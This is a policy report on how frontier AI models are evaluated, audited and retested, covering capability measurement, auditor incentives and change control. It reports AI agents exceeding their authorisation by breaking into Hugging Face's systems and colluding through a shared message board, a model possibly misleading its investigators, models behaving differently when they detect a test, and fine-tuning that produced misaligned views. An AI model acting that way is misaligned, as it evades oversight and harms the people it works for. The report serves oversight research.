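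METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses a test with 228 tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between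 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Success on these tasks may also overstate what models can do in messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these horizons from models' general capability scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a ten-hour horizon can do any ten-hour job.

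### Trials with and without a model

A randomised trial measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they otherwise couldn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

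Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

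Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers looked at all the tasks together and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

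Results from question sets are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Evidently, someone can know the right answer and still be unable to get an experiment to work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video.

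This trial does not show that models are safe in biology, because it was too small to rule out an important effect, its participants were beginners, and newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time the results came out in February 2026. Repeating it for every release would be impractical, since it offered participants a total of nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time.

### Why a pass proves less than a fail

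A single working exploit proves that a model can write one, but even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts, given the model poor tools or stopped too soon. When METR changed the software around five models, two did significantly worse on the same tasks. A model may also pass a test by refusing to answer, but a user who gets round the refusal can still use the ability. SecureBio partly dealt with this by also testing an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards.

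The effect of leaked tests depends on what the test measures. When a high score on a test of knowledge counts as a fail, leaked answers make a fail less convincing because they raise the score. On a test of behaviour, leaks make a pass less convincing, because a model can learn to refuse the known questions or behave well in the known situation. For example, OpenAI built a test after the accident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That may well be a real improvement, but press reports had described the accident, so the result doesn't show whether the newer model would behave as well in a situation that nobody had written about.

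Models can also recognise that they are in a test, and may then behave differently. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit of its behaviour, and found evidence in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator can't tell how much to discount a good result.

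### How quickly tests wear out

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so neither can measure much improvement in a stronger model.

Within weeks, METR's January 2026 tasks were becoming too easy to show the limits of what models could do. The table below uses METR's figures and, for the last model, those in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

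| Model | Released | Time horizon in hours | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 12.5 |

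The estimate for Opus 4.6 is much less certain because few tasks were too hard for it. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too conservative.

METR has since added longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon of the best models on METR's original tasks doubled about every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours in a year. Timing one person on one task of that length would take nearly two and a half working weeks,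 and METR would need many such tasks.

METR also tried tasks that need judgement and have no answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff didn't consider any of them useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This is a problem for regulators worried about automated AI research, because choosing what to study depends heavily on judgement.

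### When a developer can't rule a danger out

A developer whose model starts to fail cheap tests can run more expensive ones. If those also leave doubt, the developer can assume the danger may be present and keep strong safeguards in place.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports how the model compared with the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it held the second judgement "with some uncertainty". It kept the biological safeguards it had used on Fable 5.

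The November card for the next version, 5.2, describes an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without it. But no team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was. These results support the view that the model speeds up experts a lot without replacing their judgement, although the time saved was estimated rather than measured against teams without the model.

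Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it. This is a serious criticism because, if a developer decides what a score means only after seeing it, each new model can be a little more capable than the last without any of them being judged to cross the threshold.

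Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, safety depends on whether its safeguards work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that filters miss some harmful requests, that attacks improve, and that controls on a model's answers don't stop someone from stealing its weights. A regulator would therefore need evidence about the company's security and monitoring as well as about the model.

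### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes the argument and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

The developer of a frontier model starts with a claim, for example that releasing the model will not materially raise the risk of a biological attack. The developer then breaks the claim into parts that evidence can support. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to help with such an attack. If test results no longer support that, the developer might argue that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and that monitoring catches 90% of the rest before anyone can do harm. Together these would let through one dangerous request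 in 1,000.

Writing the argument out exposes its assumptions. The one-in-1,000 figure holds only if the filter and the monitoring fail independently, but a disguised request that gets past one may also get past the other. If the monitoring missed every request that got past the filter, the figure would be one in 100. A pass mark for the filter alone would not reveal this. A safety case can also include conditions under which it expires. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings should lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

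Critics from older industries worry that people who set out to prove a system safe will overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias and that analysts should look for ways the system could cause harm. The standard example is the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

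Paying someone to argue the opposite side only helps if that person can see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and note which ones depended on redacted material, but outside readers can't check them.

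A safety case also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so a regulator would still need to set a limit. Safety cases are probably better than a single pass mark for frontier models, whose safety depends on several layers of protection, but they need regulators skilled enough to reject a case that is persuasive but flawed.

### What regulators can rely on

When a model clearly fails a safety evaluation, a regulator can reasonably act on the result. If testers have a working exploit, for example, the regulator can require stronger safeguards or, where the law allows, hold back the release. Regulators can also rely on comparisons between a model and its predecessor, provided the testers used the same tasks and tools and the old model didn't already score near the maximum.

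They shouldn't treat a pass as proof that a model is harmless, or write a specific score into a statute. A 40-hour limit on a model's time horizon, for instance, would be more precise than the measurement, since the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The laboratory trial shows that they also can't judge the size of a real-world danger from a question set.

A pass is stronger evidence when the developer reports how hard the testers tried, including how many hours they spent, what tools they used and whether they had a version of the model without safeguards. Regulators could also require developers to state before testing what result would change their decision, which would address Mowshowitz's complaint with little effort.

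The tests' reliability also depends on the danger. They are most reliable for cyberattacks, where a tester can run the exploit. In biology, the most realistic tests take months and may still be inconclusive. The tests are least reliable for loss of control, because testers need to know how a model behaves when it detects no sign of testing.

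## Who should run the tests and who should pay

A passing result is only as reliable as the tester's search for problems, and testers have less reason to search hard when finding a problem might lose them money or access.

| Tester | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the system best | Complete | None, since a bad result delays its own product | Large at the biggest companies, small at a start-up |
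| Paid auditor | Good at checking records, often short of AI specialists | Whatever the law or contract provides | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Can grow as clients pay for more audits |
| Non-profit evaluator | Deep, but often in one field, such as biology | Usually whatever the developer offers | Stronger if it takes no fee, but it needs the developer's goodwill | Often a few dozen staff or fewer |
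| Government body | Can use secret intelligence about weapons and attackers | Compulsory if the law says so | Free of the developer's money, but exposed to politics | Depends on its budget |

Developers will do most of the testing under any mandate, because they have the model months before anyone else and need the results to build it. It is harder to decide who should check their work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

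The best evidence on whether an auditor's pay distorts its findings comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards that looked strict: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

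Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old rules paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800.
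- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

The colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For fine particles from boilers, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

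Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, but almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely imposed its toughest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but usually did on plants that emitted more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad report was likely to bring a tough penalty. Illinois may have the same problem, since an adverse audit finding there carries no penalty of its own.

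### How far the trial carries over

The researchers made all the changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat readings, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the people doing the repeat readings might start colluding with the auditors.

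Bias audits of hiring tools are probably the closest match in AI, because there are many employers, the calculation is standard, and the company being audited normally pays. New York City could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and have a second firm recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records. The state Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement suggests a second check would find problems.

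The comparison is weaker for frontier models. Random assignment does less to keep evaluators independent when there are only a few evaluators and a few developers, because they will work together repeatedly. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive.

Re-checking would work for some tests of frontier models. If the developer keeps the exact version of the model that was tested, a second tester can repeat a hacking exercise under conditions closer to the original than anyone could arrange when re-testing a chimney's emissions. Re-checks are less useful for overall judgements of how dangerous a model is.

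The trial also suggests that price is a warning sign that is easy to check. If audits sell for less than the work costs, some auditors are probably not doing the work.

### Four levels of assurance

To tell whether a price is suspiciously low, a regulator has to know what a proper audit of a frontier developer involves. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates.

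| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, test logs, unredacted safety cases and staff interviews | Carelessness, weak security and cherry-picked results | By mid-2026 |
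| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | AAL-3 access plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The two highest levels need technology that doesn't yet work at the necessary scale, such as ways to prove what a data centre has been computing without revealing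 trade secrets. The dates for reaching those levels assume heavy investment.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This is a fairly modest request, because neither level would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditors. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. At these prices, cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, though some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI and could gain from more auditing.

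### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how money and access work in practice. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI let outsiders study what had happened. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had been using a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

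The team had unusually good access. OpenAI handed over about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions. But OpenAI and the team had planned only one two-day visit, which grew to three visits. During the first two, the team had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected. After the team reported the gap, OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set. METR writes that the extra visits substantially changed its report, so a strict two-day limit would have produced a worse one.

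OpenAI also controlled the limits of the inquiry. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved or search the company's systems themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work, although METR states that any important redactions are noted in the report.

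METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It needed the models because many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, called the result a "slop-vestigation". The article also points out that the company under investigation supplied both the tool and the funding.

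That criticism is fair, though METR itself disclosed the arrangement. The credits alone cost as much as an entire AAL-1 audit might, and a non-profit that had to buy them could afford very few investigations. A public fund for computing costs would solve this part of the problem and let the investigators use another company's model for the reading.

An evaluator that turns down a fee still depends on the developer to invite it back, so it isn't fully independent. METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outside evaluators, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to enter, so they should feel less of this pressure.

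Companies can still give outside testers extensive access voluntarily. For a risk report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. But voluntary testing covers only the companies that agree to it. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before release.

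### Government testers

A public body doesn't need a developer's fee, and a law can give it access to the models. Its main difficulty is hiring enough people who understand them. Britain's AI Security Institute has gone furthest, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to figures Brundage and colleagues collected for January 2026. They put METR at 21 to 50 employees. CAISI, the American equivalent, had substantially fewer resources than the British institute, which is a problem for OpenAI's plan to send the most capable American models through it.

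New York is building its own centre at Binghamton University, a public university. In January, SUNY (2026), the state university system, announced a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state. In November, Governor Hochul gave the centre the job of testing frontier systems independently, doing research and training experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). It will bring together more than 80 scientists (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026) and use computing power from Empire AI, a state initiative (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026).

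The centre has people and computers, but according to Sina Finance's *纽约州州长霍楚尔推出全美首个州级AI测试项目* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American press report, its researchers will see only what companies must disclose by law, and models still in development will stay confidential. They can test public products and look for weak points in the safety frameworks that the RAISE Act will require from January. They could not have examined the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. The budget is also small by British standards. If the $55 million had to last five years, it would provide $11 million a year.

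The EU has stronger powers, because the Commission can demand access to a model. Since June 2026 it has also had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel warns that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the Commission can use its powers to investigate, TNW reports.

### Changing who pays and who supervises

Banning fees that depend on the result, as Illinois does, stops companies from directly paying for a favorable one, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives. Insurers or large customers in sensitive industries could pay, or a regulator could run a fund with money from an industry levy. They don't choose between these because there is so little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat.

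A levy looks the most promising for frontier developers, partly because it is closest to what worked there. If ten developers had combined revenue of $100 billion and each needed a $1 million audit, a levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise the $10 million required. The regulator could then choose the auditors. Insurers are less suitable here because their policies would exclude much of the harm from a catastrophe.

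Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit overseer modelled on the board that supervises American financial auditors, with government approving its standards. The overseer could accredit auditors, have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation for bad work. Accreditation would come in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. A private body could pay more than the government, which matters when AI companies are competing for the same people.

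Some independence rules from financial auditing would be hard to apply to AI. Accountants often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. An auditor paid equally by five frontier developers, with no other clients, would get 20% of its fees from each. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would ban direct holdings for lead auditors and require other team members to disclose theirs, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few people to do the work.

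### Too few auditors

The shortage of qualified people is a serious objection to compulsory audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. If a law requires more audits than these people can do well, inexperienced firms will presumably sell quick audits that customers trust anyway.

Whether there are enough auditors depends on how many audits the law requires. Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes eight people six months, or four person-years. Auditing 15 developers once a year would then take 60 person-years, a large but not impossible share of the existing workforce. Brundage and colleagues similarly think broad coverage is achievable at the lower levels, but universal audits at the highest level are not. They would recruit university researchers and have accounting and security firms work with AI specialists.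 Auditors may also need protection from lawsuits by companies unhappy with an honest result.

Testing thousands of hiring or credit tools would require many more auditors, but most of that work calls for statisticians, who are much easier to find than people who can judge whether a model might escape control.

If legislators wait for enough auditors before passing a law, they could wait a long time, since few people will train for a job that hardly exists. A fixed future date, such as the start of the Illinois audits in 2028, gives firms a reason to hire and time to do it. Brundage and colleagues also want public reports, at least quarterly, on how many audits the field can carry out and how good those audits are. With those figures, legislators could start with AAL-1 and require AAL-2 once enough people could do it properly.

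## When a test has to be repeated

The number of auditors needed to carry out a testing law also depends on how often tests must be repeated. A test result describes one version of a system at one time, and it can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

### Why a result expires

The most obvious reason to repeat a test is a new version of the model. A developer may train the model further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) or compress it so that it costs less to run. The software and hardware around the model can change too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists new system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model), different chips, and routing errors that send requests to a badly configured server. All of these can alter the model's answers without changing its weights.

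A system's users and data also change. A hospital may start treating different patients, or job applicants may start writing their CVs with a chatbot. Finally, testers get better at testing. A model that fails a hacking exercise in January may complete it in June because someone has given it better tools. In that case the January result was too low from the start.

### Decline in hospitals and changes online

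A model's performance can decline even when its software stays the same. Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt University used 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict kidney injury, then ran them on patients from the next nine years. The models stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. A retest that reported only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this. Decline can also be sudden, as in April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms.

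Language models that run on a company's servers can change without their users knowing. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (online addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour, most of them for weeks or months. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words or word fragments of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted only unusually large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year across all the endpoints they tracked. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and none of the providers the researchers contacted would give details.

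Many such changes may be harmless, but some shifts in behaviour are large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 under the same model name. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, so their methods may explain part of the gap, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both tests.

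A model's name does not reliably identify the version a tester examined. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found ten releases over 19 months under the single name "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek announced these releases, but a test result that gives only the name could refer to any of them. None of the nine developers in the study gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model on sale is the one in its safety report. The hosting company Replicate makes this kind of check possible by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later check whether the version has changed.

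### Three ways to schedule a retest

| Schedule | What it catches best | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Slow changes in users and data; faults that only newer tests can find | Anything that happens between tests | A full test each time, even if nothing has changed |
| After a defined change | New versions and new uses | Changes in users and data; updates that nobody reports | Low for a stable product, high for one with weekly updates |
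| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes and common failures | Rare failures; faults that don't show in the data collected | Little per check, but staff have to investigate alarms |

If a serious fault appears on a random date, a yearly test will find it after six months on average, and a test every six months will find it after three. If each test cost $1 million, halving the wait would cost an extra $1 million a year.

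A retesting schedule based on changes depends on how the law defines a change. Suppose a retest is due whenever an update lowers accuracy by at least two percentage points. A developer could then release ten updates that each lower it by one point, for a total drop of ten points, without a retest. Each update should therefore be compared with the last fully tested version as well as the previous one.

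Monitoring can be cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly check costs $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 to $332 for two older methods. But the check only shows that something has changed, so someone still has to run a proper test. An hourly check that wrongly reported a change 5% of the time would raise 438 false alarms a year, so the researchers set a very high threshold for reporting one. The method also depends on providers returning the necessary probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

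Brundage and colleagues would combine the three schedules, with periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the product. This seems right, although the periodic reviews needn't be evenly spaced. Recalls of AI medical devices are concentrated in the first year after clearance, so a regulator could require the first retest after three months and allow longer gaps later.

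### What the laws require

| Law | Task | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Bias audit of a hiring tool | Every year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance audit of a frontier developer | Every year from 2028 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Compliance audit, plus a judgement on whether the developer's framework is adequate | Twice a year |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New conformity assessment | After a substantial modification |
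| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring by the provider | Throughout the system's life |

The American laws in the table use fixed dates. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft federal bill would also have auditors assess whether a developer's framework is good enough. This assessment matters more than the extra audit each year, because auditing twice as often doesn't improve a weak framework.

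The EU mainly requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the act, or that alters the system's intended purpose. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool would probably need a new assessment if it replaced the underlying model without having planned to, but not if it retrained the tool in a way it had already assessed and documented. The vendor makes this judgement itself, and Abraham and Bucknall complain that terms such as "substantial modification" rarely come with clear thresholds for behaviour. Systems that need a notified body also face a fixed time limit, because their certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products.

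The EU's monitoring duty covers some of what this trigger misses. Providers must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their high-risk systems perform. The act originally set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template for these plans. In July the European Parliament and Council replaced the binding template with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

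### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed method for planned changes. A medical device maker must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the agency reviews future changes along with the device, and the maker can then introduce them without a new application.

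The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is not binding and keeps the three-part structure of the FDA's December 2024 edition, which describes the process in detail:

1. The maker lists a small number of specific changes. These can include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another brand of scanner, or improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.
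2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the test, the pass mark and how it will inform users. The developers must not have access to the test data.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan and authorises it with the device.
5. The maker carries out a change and tests the new version against both the original and the latest one. If the new version passes, the maker can release it. If it fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it, unless the cause turns out to be unrelated to the plan, in which case it may test again.

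The plan does not cover a new intended use or groups of patients beyond those the FDA authorised. It also does not cover a listed change if the maker departs from the protocol, for example by using a different standard to decide which diagnoses were correct. Significant changes of this kind are likely to need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, confirms that this is still the case under the current edition of the guidance.

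### Retraining an X-ray tool

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes so that radiologists can read the urgent images first. The agency leaves the numbers blank, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose the original version finds 85% of misplaced tubes and wrongly flags 10% of correctly placed ones. The maker plans to retrain it on new X-rays. Under the protocol, the maker may release a new version only if the whole 95% interval for the share of misplaced tubes found is above 85%, and the whole interval for false alarms is below 12%. The new version must also do no worse than the one on sale. The test set has 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 1,600 with correctly placed ones.

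| Version | Misplaced tubes found | 95% interval | False alarms | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 364 of 400 (91%) | 88.2% to 93.8% | 160 of 1,600 (10%) | 8.5% to 11.5% | Release |
| Second retraining | 350 of 400 (87.5%) | 84.3% to 90.7% | 160 of 1,600 (10%) | 8.5% to 11.5% | Don't release |

The second retraining scored above the original 85%, but the difference could be due to chance, and the first retraining, which is already on sale, does better. The maker therefore keeps the first retraining in use.

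The maker could still cheat, or fool itself, by trying many versions. If it tested 20 versions that were no better than the original, and the results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed the 85% test by luck. The FDA therefore suggests that makers explain how they will prevent bias if they use the same test data repeatedly. Using new X-rays for each test would be the safest option, but also the most expensive.

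If the maker then trained the software to detect collapsed lungs as well, the maker would have to submit a new application, even if the new function were just as accurate. The plan the FDA approved is for finding feeding tubes, and missing a collapsed lung is a different risk.

### Harder to bound: general-purpose models

The FDA's method works because each device has a defined job, so a tester knows which X-rays to use and which mistakes count. A general-purpose model has no defined job, and training meant to change one behaviour can change others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to assert that AI should enslave humanity. A change control plan that tested only the code the model wrote would have missed that second change.

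Even a broader retest can miss a change. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and then tested them for self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and willingness to help with harmful requests. When one model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The models were small and the training data was deliberately bad, but the result is a good reason to test an update in every setting that customers can choose.

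A developer could still promise in advance to limit how far an update changes a model's behaviour. If the old and new versions each gave harmful answers to 20 of 400 independent questions, the developer could rule out a rise of more than about three percentage points. That would help with common faults such as flattery or bad medical advice, but not with rare disasters, because an increase from one catastrophic answer in a million to one in 10,000 would fall well within the limit.

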